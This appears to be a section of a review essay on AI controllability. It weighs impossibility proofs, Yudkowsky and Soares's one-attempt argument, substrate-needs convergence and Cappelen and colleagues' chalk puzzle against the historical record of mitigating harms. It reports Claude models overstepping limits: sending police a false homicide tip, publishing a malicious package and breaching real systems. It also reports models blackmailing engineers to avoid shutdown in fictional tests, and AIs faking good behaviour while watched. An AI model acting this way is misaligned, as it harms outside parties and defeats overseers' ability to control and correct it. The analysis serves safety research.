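*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies risks to human survival, objected that engineers do not need to check arbitrary programs. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) had already noted that the impossibility proof worked "only for arbitrary programs".

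This objection alone does not defeat step 2. If a single machine would run any program it was given, nobody could predict its behaviour for every input. But as CSER pointed out, engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary either. CSER still expected complex AI systems to be hard to predict in practice.

Particular cases can be very hard. Alfonseca and colleagues gave the example of busy beavers, tiny imaginary computers that write the most symbols possible for their size before stopping. No procedure can identify all of them. In 1989, two researchers found one with five internal states that runs for 47,176,870 steps, but when Alfonseca's paper came out, nobody had proved that no other five-state machine could beat it. An online collaboration did in 2024, with a computer-checked proof. The question could be settled without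 a general method, but it took 35 years for machines with only five states.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses the same mathematics to argue for building an AI from parts and operations with proved properties, instead of trying to test an arbitrary one afterwards. It also proposes making the AI stop after a limited number of steps. If the AI's inputs are *L* bits long, someone could then in principle test all 2^*L* of them. But a message of 1,000 characters takes about 8,000 bits, so this would require 2^8,000 tests, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

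Melo and colleagues therefore preferred a filter, a second program called the judge that examines each output before it takes effect and replaces any bad one with a harmless default. Like antivirus software that monitors a program as it runs, the judge does not have to predict anything.

That leaves the problem of defining the judge, which Melo and colleagues called the main practical difficulty. The judge would have to recognise every harmful output, including plans cleverer than any its makers had thought of. Every situation also needs a harmless default. A chatbot can usually refuse to answer, but a car that stops dead on a motorway may kill someone. Melo and colleagues also acknowledged that guaranteed stopping makes alignment checkable but does not ensure it.

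Gumbau Mezquita (2026) answered them in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He agreed that people can in principle check a single fixed, finite system. But an AI that rewrites its own code may become a different system, and he proved that no procedure can determine in every case whether the next version will still be safe. He argued that asking another AI to check does not help, because any AI able to do this would itself need checking.

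His proof shows that no procedure can judge every change correctly. Engineers could instead accept only changes that come with a proof of safety. A simple program can check such a proof, even if only a far more capable program could have found it. The engineers would have to define safety precisely and would reject many harmless changes. Gumbau Mezquita says that such methods, like sealed environments, sacrifice generality, speed or exactness.

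*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) applies similar mathematics to gatekeepers for AI agents. Even an oracle, an imaginary device that can always determine whether an ordinary program will stop, would not remove the problem. A machine that could consult the oracle still could not always determine whether other machines with the same access would stop. These results clarify what certainty would require, but they do not rule out a useful AI that meets those requirements.

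Yao made the much stronger claim that safe AI through machine learning is a logical contradiction. People use machine learning because they cannot write down all the rules for complex behaviour, and he argued that they therefore cannot provide examples that teach all the rules of safety either. This is a good argument that machine learning cannot make AI perfectly safe. But programs learn to recognise faces from incomplete examples, and how many mistakes they make is an empirical question.

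Yao supported the claim with five mathematical results. One is that perfectly safe AIs have "measure zero" among all possible AIs, so choosing an AI at random would never produce one. This doesn't rule out deliberately building an AI that is very close to perfectly safe. Another result is that checking safety is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, though many cases may be easy. Yao argued that his results also cover small errors, but he explicitly assumed that safety must hold for every possible input.

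He concluded that people must limit AI's capability, accept some risk or find new safety methods. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also calls for scrutiny of the assumptions behind alignment research and of the opportunities lost by pursuing its technical approaches.

### One attempt, with everyone at stake

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made an argument that needs no impossibility result. Yampolskiy quotes an earlier remark in which Yudkowsky distinguished a proof of impossibility from "I can't see any way to do that", and said he had only ever meant the latter. In 2022, Yudkowsky guessed that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. His and Soares's argument is that nobody will have time to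 write that textbook by trial and error:

1. Developers train AIs instead of designing them piece by piece, so they cannot reliably choose what an AI ends up wanting.
2. A superintelligence that wanted something even slightly different from what people want would take the resources they need to live, and nobody could stop it.
3. Developers can learn from failures only while AIs are too weak to do this, and a method that works on a weak AI may fail on a strong one.
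4. So developers must succeed on the first attempt that matters, using methods they have never tested under those conditions.
5. So if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die.

According to this argument, neither prevention nor mitigation would work in practice. Present methods would not give the AI the right aims, and nobody could limit the damage once it had the wrong ones. In the grades used for the historical claims, this is a claim that control is not practicable.

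Yudkowsky and Soares compared controlling a misaligned AI with three kinds of engineering, including building space probes, which engineers cannot reach after launch. NASA lost contact with Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit, and could not inspect it to find out what had gone wrong. A superintelligence might likewise be impossible to correct, because it could resist attempts to change it.

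Nuclear reactors illustrate two more difficulties, speed and a narrow margin for error. When a uranium atom splits, more than 99% of the neutrons come out almost at once, but about 0.65% emerge seconds later, and operators depend on the late ones to keep changes slow. If each split atom causes an average of 1.001 others to split, the reactor's power takes most of a minute to double, but at an average of 1.01, it can multiply many times in a second. Yudkowsky and Soares feared that an AI that improves AI could similarly accelerate out of control before people understood what was happening. Safety equipment can also make an accident worse. At Chernobyl, control rods with graphite tips briefly increased the reaction as they went in.

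In computer security, a defence has to hold even in the strange cases that an attacker looks for. A misaligned superintelligence would be an attacker searching for gaps in its own restrictions. Yudkowsky and Soares argued that AI combines the difficulties of all three fields, and that AI developers understand their machines much less well than reactor engineers understand reactors.

The value of second chances is easy to calculate. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is:

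1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 0.97

With one attempt, it is 0.5. Learning from each failure would widen the gap. The comparisons give good reason to expect a hard problem, but they do not show how likely the only attempt is to fail.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had replied to an earlier version of this argument in 2022. He agreed that there would be only one critical attempt, but he expected experiments on weaker AIs to teach researchers a lot beforehand about what works. In a 2025 review of the book, the philosopher William MacAskill objected that it relied on a sudden leap in capability without properly defending that assumption. If AIs improve in smaller steps, developers can study each new AI and use it to help make the next one safe.

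Yudkowsky and Soares think gradual progress does not solve the main problem, because at some point an AI will have its first real chance to take over, and its earlier behaviour may not predict well what it does then. The disagreement is therefore largely about how well lessons from weaker AIs apply to stronger ones.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by testing the safeguards instead of the AI's intentions. In 2023, Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had OpenAI's model GPT-4 write code and assumed it might be working against them. A red team, playing the attacker, used GPT-4 to try to get hidden flaws past a weaker but trusted model and a limited amount of human checking. Such tests measure whether an AI could do harm if it tried. But they depend on the red team finding attacks at least as good as the AI's own, which becomes harder as AIs become more capable than people.

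Instead of giving up, Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that stops anyone from building superintelligence, with inspectors monitoring large collections of advanced chips. They suggested setting the limit for unmonitored chips as low as eight of the best chips from 2024, and making it illegal to publish research on more powerful AI methods.

### Control that can never lapse

An AI that passed its first critical test would still have to remain safe afterwards. Forrest Landry, a philosopher of design, and Remmelt Ellen, who has developed and publicised his argument, hold that no AI able to sustain itself could remain safe indefinitely. They call the process "substrate-needs convergence", where the substrate is the material a machine is made of:

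1. A fully self-sufficient AI would run the mines, factories and power stations that make its own parts.
2. Its hardware and code would keep changing as it learned and replaced those parts.
3. Changes that happened to help the parts last longer or multiply would spread, whether or not anyone intended them.
4. Machines and the factories that make them thrive on heat, cold and chemicals that would kill people.
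5. The AI can measure, predict and correct only a small share of its effects on the world, while selection acts on all of them.
6. So the AI would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for people, even if it started with good aims.

This is the strongest of the futility claims because, on this view, control is impossible and harm can be neither prevented nor mitigated in the long run, even if the AI was aligned at first. Ellen compares the hope of permanent control to the search for a perpetual motion machine, which no amount of ingenuity could produce.

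He uses a parasite to explain how selection might bypass intelligence. *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled organism, reproduces in cats. It can weaken an infected rat's fear of the smell of cats, which makes the rat easier to catch. The rat is far more capable than the parasite but does not notice what is happening to it. An AI might similarly fail to notice code or hardware that was altering its behaviour.

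The length of time is not enough to prove the conclusion. Suppose that people have a 10% chance of losing control in every decade. The chance of keeping control for 500 years is then:

0.9^50 ≈ 0.005

But if the risk starts at 10% and halves every decade, the chance of never losing control is about 81%. The argument therefore works only if the risk stays high or falls too slowly. Steps 3 and 5 are meant to explain why it would.

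Critics have disputed those steps. Selection requires parts that vary and pass on their variations, but an AI could check each copy against the original and decide which designs its factories build. It might also use many safeguards that would all have to fail together. People sometimes resist material incentives for generations, as Hindus in India have by not eating cattle. One critic concluded that Landry and Ellen had described a plausible danger but had not shown that it was unavoidable.

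Ellen replied that redundancy works in aircraft because conditions are fairly stable and engineers know what needs correcting. A machine that keeps learning will take in things its designers did not foresee, and its safeguards may no longer be adequate. This is a reasonable doubt about any fixed set of safeguards, but it does not establish that an AI could never improve its safeguards quickly enough. That depends on rates nobody can yet measure. Landry has estimated that the process would cause extinction across the ecosystem in less than 500 years.

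Ellen also argued that restricting AI would be justified if the problem were unsolvable in practice, even if it could be solved in principle. He has worked with artists, environmentalists and military veterans on lawsuits and lobbying to limit what AI companies can do.

### Helping the climber up

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagined a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall, but it will let her climb high enough for the fall to kill her, so nobody should give it to her. They argued that AI safety work may be like the chalk:

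1. An AI will certainly fail badly at some point, directly causing at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety work raises the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.
5. So nobody should do this kind of safety work.

The argument is that prevention can only delay the failure, and that mitigation cannot be relied on to make up for the delay. Hirschman would have classed it as a perversity argument rather than a futility argument. Cappelen and colleagues presented it as a puzzle, with a conclusion that is hard to believe and premises that are hard to reject.

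Suppose, for illustration, that damage grows with the cube of an AI's power. Without safety work, the AI fails at power 2 and does 8 units of damage. Safety work delays the failure until power 4, when the damage is 64 units. Mitigation must then cut the damage by more than 87.5% to make the delay worthwhile. An 80% cut would still leave 12.8 units, which is worse than no delay.

Cappelen and colleagues described three obstacles to such a cut. The first, which they call bottlenecking, is that every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or equipment, such as a regulator, a programmer or a switch that cuts the power, and this limits its reliability. If all mitigation depends on one switch that fails one time in 20, at least 5% of the damage gets through on average. That is only 3.2 of the 64 units, but if the AI's power doubles again, the damage rises to 512 units, and 5% of that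 is 25.6.

They call the growing difficulty of getting closer to perfect safety the "perfection barrier". Each step closer is like aiming at a smaller bullseye, while destruction requires no precision. They thought this difficulty was even greater for mitigation than for prevention. Anyone can make a ripple by throwing a stone into a pond, but cancelling the ripple would take extremely precise movements, and no later measure can bring back the dead. The comparison fits repair better than containment, though, because a closed door limits a fire without undoing any of the damage.

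Their "equilibrium fluctuation" argument answered the hope that more powerful AI would also provide more powerful safeguards. Even if safeguards kept pace with AI on average, they would sometimes fall behind, and a brief gap could be disastrous once the AI was powerful enough. Their analogy was Superman and his enemy Lex Luthor both growing stronger, in which case Luthor does more damage the later he gets ahead.

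Mitigation can also do harm by making the time of failure less predictable. In the invented example, an AI that always fails at power 3 does 27 units of damage. One that is equally likely to fail at power 2 or 4 has the same average power at failure but does 36 units of damage on average.

These obstacles are plausible, but Cappelen and colleagues supported them mainly with analogies and acknowledged that they may rest on empirical assumptions. Much also depends on the premise that failure is certain. If safety work had a probability *p* of preventing the failure altogether, the expected damage in the example would be:

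64 × (1 − *p*)

This is less than 8 if *p* is above 87.5%, even with no mitigation. If *p* were 50%, mitigation would only need to cut the damage fourfold to break even. Cappelen and colleagues considered such optimism and replied that safety would have to come arbitrarily close to perfect if AI's power to do harm has no limit.

They also considered the objection that people should minimise total harm, not the harm from the first failure. Suppose that a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and that only the village can be saved. Saving it means that the first attack hits the town and is much bigger, but it still saves 2,000 lives. They accepted this, but doubted that AI disasters would be so independent of one another. An early, smaller disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a larger one, and if AI seemed safe, it might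 attract more money and become dangerous sooner.

Their argument does not cover every safety measure. Sterilising surgical instruments does not make them more dangerous later, nor do maintenance checklists make aircraft more dangerous. Even if checklists did lead to bigger aircraft and deadlier crashes, they thought the benefits of air travel would clearly outweigh the harm. They left open whether the argument applies to nuclear safety, where one accident might set off others.

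They also did not object to ordinary mitigation, such as an antiviral drug for someone an AI is about to infect, unless it encouraged people to build more powerful AI faster. And they conceded that some measures both prevent and mitigate. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab one as she fell, so climbing with them might be a good idea overall. People have to judge case by case whether AI safety work is more like chalk or like handles.

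Cappelen and colleagues suggested that their argument might support banning some AI research, restricting hardware or moving effort away from certain kinds of safety work. But this argument is hard to combine with Yudkowsky and Soares's. Cappelen and colleagues noted that if there is a maximum amount of damage, their reasoning applies only until an AI can cause that much. If the first serious failure would kill everyone, delaying it cannot raise the death toll among people now alive, and would give them more years of life.

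## How much does the record count against those arguments?

Most past successes in mitigating severe harms depended on at least some of six conditions: survivable failures, a hazard that stayed much the same, warning time, limited damage, independent safeguards and the authority to act. Most of these conditions hold at least partly for today's AI systems, but none of them might hold for an AI far more capable than people. People who disagree about whether history is any guide to AI often have different systems in mind.

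### The case for using history

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for drawing on the past. They expect AI to change society as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. Researchers may invent a better AI method quickly, but companies then have to build products, reorganise work around them and satisfy regulators. Electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics after Edison opened his first central power station. A similar delay would give people time to find problems with AI and fix them.

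Narayanan and Kapoor's main remedy is resilience, which means preparing for accidents and attacks so that they do less damage. Most of this is mitigation, and most of it happens outside the AI. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot determine whether the email is an advertisement or a scam, so training it to refuse scams will often fail. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training help whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Latter had similarly argued that a reactor's containment can work regardless of how the accident began. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same outside defences to protect people from a misaligned AI.

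They also see careless competition between companies as an old problem. American meatpackers, steamboat owners and early airlines all neglected safety until regulators made them bear the cost. They expect dangerous systems to fail while the stakes are low. A robot told to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" might steal them or break traffic laws. Its owners would then shut it down and redesign it, long before anybody trusted it with an important decision.

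*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) cites the early internet as a precedent. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down large shopping sites and search engines. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing programs automatically and releasing fixes faster, and nobody had to restrict access to computers.

This is a good argument about AI systems like today's and their near successors. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI, and they leave out military uses. They write only "We do not know" about what might follow the world they describe. They also see no set of similar past events from which anyone could calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and they use history to choose between policies rather than to estimate that probability.

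*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this does not make AI continuous with past technologies. That is correct, because a sudden change could still follow a slow start.

In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) compared today's AI to the first nuclear reactors, whose unsafe designs engineers kept in check with added safety devices. They took Chernobyl as proof that such devices are not enough, and proposed teaching an AI values from the start of its training instead of adding them at the end. But Chernobyl also lacked a Western-style containment building, and the one at Three Mile Island held when half the core melted. Nuclear history therefore supports strong outer barriers at least as much as it supports safer designs. Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that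 their method might serve as one more layer of protection.

A comparison can also be useful where two technologies differ. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and found that many use it to warn about what will not work. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got into the wartime atomic bomb project despite its strict security. He concluded that a leading AI team could not put off safety research until just before it built a powerful system, because rivals would be close behind, leaving it little time.

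### Why AI may be different

A misaligned AI might work against its own safeguards. The historical record includes opponents who adapted, such as German bomber crews and malware writers, but they attacked from outside. An AI might act from inside, while writing the code, running the tests or checking the work of other AIs.

The worst failures might also be irreversible. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) points out that engineers cannot ethically test a system until it fails if the failure could destroy civilisation. Commercial aviation regulators aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie doesn't propose that number for AI, because AI has no comparable accident statistics, no complete list of the ways it can fail, and no guarantee that it will behave the same way next year. Navaie takes from aviation only the principle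 that people should demand stronger evidence of safety when a failure would be worse and harder to undo.

Finally, a realistic trial may be impossible, as Parnas said of the missile shield. An AI might behave well in a test because it can tell that it is being tested. Suppose that one AI in ten is dangerous, that a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones, and that every safe one passes. Out of 1,000 AIs, 900 safe ones and 10 dangerous ones pass, so about 1.1% of those that pass are dangerous. If the dangerous ones recognise the test and behave well until it is over, all 100 of them pass, and the developers learn nothing because 10% of the AIs that pass are dangerous, the same share as before the test.

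These objections apply most strongly to a superintelligence and less to present systems, which have already failed in public several times without doing irreversible damage.

### The six conditions

| Condition | Today's systems | An AI far more capable than people |
|---|---|---|
| Survivable failures | Yes, so far | Perhaps not the first serious one |
| A hazard that stays the same | Each model does, but companies soon replace it | No, because it could adapt on purpose |
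| Warning time | Often hours, enough for automatic blocking | Unknown, and it might hide the signs |
| Limited damage | Yes, while people limit what it can reach | No known limit |
| Independent safeguards | Only in part | Doubtful, since it could look for shared weaknesses |
| Authority to act | Yes, but unevenly used | Probably only in advance |

The answers for today's systems rest on incidents, tests and published methods, but the answers for a far more capable AI are judgements about something nobody has built.

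### What companies noticed, and when

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic was testing the model by having it make up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the company had told the model not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

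The police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of outside defence, and it worked, but it probably also helped to keep the failure hidden. Anthropic found the tip in its own logs 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing until the company told them in October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

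Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others in which Claude had exploited a software flaw on a server or got round a restriction to reach data. The company judged that the effects were minimal. It turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

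More serious failures had come to light over the summer. In four incidents, Anthropic's testing partner had asked Claude models to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but they did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traced this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

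Anthropic's report of 9 September on these incidents contains evidence that the company was learning, but late. One incident happened in January, but a search of about 141,000 records missed it, and staff found it only in August. They then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, which counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that dangerous systems will fail early, low-stakes tests.

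The company also had to correct its first explanation. In July it said that the models seemed to believe they were attacking a simulation. By September it thought they had read the evidence in a biased way that let them continue the task. When its researchers recreated the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The recreation was a simulation, and the newer models said so before every harmful action, so these rates may not carry over to the real world.

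Other lessons have taken developers about a year to learn. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour on one such test to about zero. Training them directly on cases like the test also improved their scores on it, but not their results in separate audits. So developers can fix a failure on the test where they found it without fixing the underlying problem.

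Outsiders are starting to check this work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside an independent report on the same runs. For the four earlier incidents, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wide access to its records and let staff share confidential information with METR's investigators.

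Such checking is still rare in published research. Navaie looked at ten papers on AI alignment, and none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. The sample is tiny and he judged every paper himself, but the true share of alignment papers that cite such a check is unlikely to be much above a quarter. The law may not make up for the missing checks either. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the European Union's duty to report AI incidents has important limits and that some incidents could go unreported.

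So today's failures are survivable, and companies learn from them. But people learn from a failure only after they notice it, and two months is a long time for software. Smallpox teams had about two weeks between rounds of infection, while each run in Anthropic's four incidents lasted only about 10 to 34 hours.

### Hours of warning and fifteen infected systems

At that speed, a defence has to be automatic, like an airbag, to act in time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, describes one. A program watches for a model that tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

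The slow spread of AI through the economy gives less warning than it may seem to. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can do harm without waiting for companies to reorganise their work. The same would be true of a misaligned AI that broke into computers by itself.

Each model stays the same after training, which makes it easier to study than most hazards. Accident investigators can rarely rerun an accident with one thing changed, but Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its attack, changed the evidence in front of it and watched what it did. It stopped only when they made it unmistakable that the systems were real. However, Anthropic already had two newer models to test by the time it published these results, and a finding about one model may not apply to the next. A far more capable AI might also change its own behaviour in response to what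 people learned about it, much as malware writers change their code in response to what defenders learn.

The damage has been limited mainly because the systems had access to so little. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that an AI agent controlling almost every consumer device might destroy data on a catastrophic scale, and they want to prevent any one system from becoming so widespread. For today's AI, the size of the worst failure depends largely on how much access people grant. A superintelligence might get access that nobody had granted, and then restricting what people grant would no longer limit the damage.

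### Safeguards that fail together

Developers increasingly rely on defence in depth because no single method is good enough. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) showed how much the effectiveness of this approach depends on the safeguards failing independently. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together only once in ten billion times, but if they always failed under the same circumstances, they would all fail together 10% of the time and protect no better than one.

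Real safeguards probably fall somewhere in between. Three independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, like the smoke detector, sprinkler and door in the house fire, all fail together 0.1% of the time. Now add a 5% chance of some shared cause that disables all three at once. The chance of total failure becomes:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.051, or 5.1%

This is about 50 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would only reduce it to 5.01%, but one that also failed 10% of the time and that the shared cause could not affect would reduce it to about 0.5%.

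Dung and Mai looked for shared causes of failure by checking seven methods of training or designing a safe AI against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the cheapest methods had nearly the same weaknesses. In the first, people rate an AI's answers and training rewards the ones they like. In the second, another AI does the rating. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger AI. All three might fail if AI capabilities jumped suddenly, if an AI learned early on to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer was no easier than producing it.

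A different pair of methods looked more promising. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner, which might expose an AI that was only pretending to share its makers' aims. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside an AI that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Each method covers most of the other's weaknesses, but both could fail if an AI generalized wrongly from its training. Of the seven methods, only a proposed "Scientist AI", which would answer questions without pursuing goals, seemed to avoid that problem. But it would probably be less capable than its competitors, so companies would have a reason not to use it.

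Dung and Mai call this analysis exploratory. They judged each method by reasoning and did not measure how often any two fail together. Two methods may both be vulnerable to deception but fail on different occasions. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and safety tests, which may be more independent of training. But an AI's mistaken reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it, so even these two can share a weakness.

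The four incidents at Anthropic also had a shared cause. All of them happened in tests from the same partner, with the same mistake about internet access, while the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off for testing. Engineers can correct this coincidence of setup, but a capable opponent would look for such coincidences, so it is harder to keep safeguards independent against an adapting attacker than against accidents.

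### Who could stop it?

Companies can act quickly if they choose to, as Anthropic did when it cut its tests off from the internet. Governments have been slower. Kapoor and Narayanan call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming and blame decades of accumulated procedures and vetoes. Some measures also become less effective once a model is publicly available to download, because nobody can recall every copy. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that such models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

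With a superintelligence, people might have to use their authority before anything went wrong, and in many countries at once. Nuclear history offers mixed evidence on whether they would. Hatz recounts that the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal, would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons was more successful. By then the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

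### What this does to the four arguments

The record weakens the argument based on the proof that no guard can be perfect. Cohen published a similar proof about virus detectors in 1987, yet antivirus programs have been useful. An imperfect guard is worthless only if a single failure is intolerable, and the proof does not show that one would be. Anyone who makes this argument about superintelligence must therefore also rely on the argument that people will get only one attempt.

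The record also weakens the argument that safety work makes the eventual disaster worse, though less decisively. Drivers offset at most part of the benefit of safer cars, and fatal accidents became far rarer as airlines flew many more people. There are exceptions, such as the Fermi reactor's loose zirconium. Hatz also describes a mathematical model of technology races in which investing in safety can raise overall risk by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner. Cappelen and colleagues had already accepted that their argument does not fit aircraft maintenance. They could still be right about AI, but they would need evidence from AI to show it.

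The record counts very little against Landry and Ellen's argument that control would have to last forever. Their concern is what a self-sustaining AI might do over centuries, and the longest relevant records cover decades. The 77 years without an accidental nuclear war would not be surprising even if the risk were 1% a year. Protections do lapse, as they did when central-line infections rose in 2020, but hospitals could recover from that. Smallpox has not returned since the late 1970s because almost none of the virus is left, so it is a better precedent for not having a hazard than for controlling one indefinitely.

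The record supports only one of these arguments, that people will get a single attempt, and only if the argument describes superintelligence correctly. Every clear success came against a harm that people could survive and try again to reduce. Where one failure would be intolerable and the opponent could adapt, as in a large nuclear attack, pessimists have been right so far. There are few such cases, and none shows that an AI will become an opponent of this kind or that it would be misaligned if it did.

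Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, and past experience is mixed. Small tests of emergency reactor cooling failed badly in 1970, but the cooling worked when engineers tried it on a real nuclear core eight years later. Anthropic's tests erred in the other direction, giving no warning of what its models would do on the open internet. Developers could measure directly how well lessons carry over by using tests on each model to predict how the next one will behave, publishing the predictions before its release, and letting outsiders score them.
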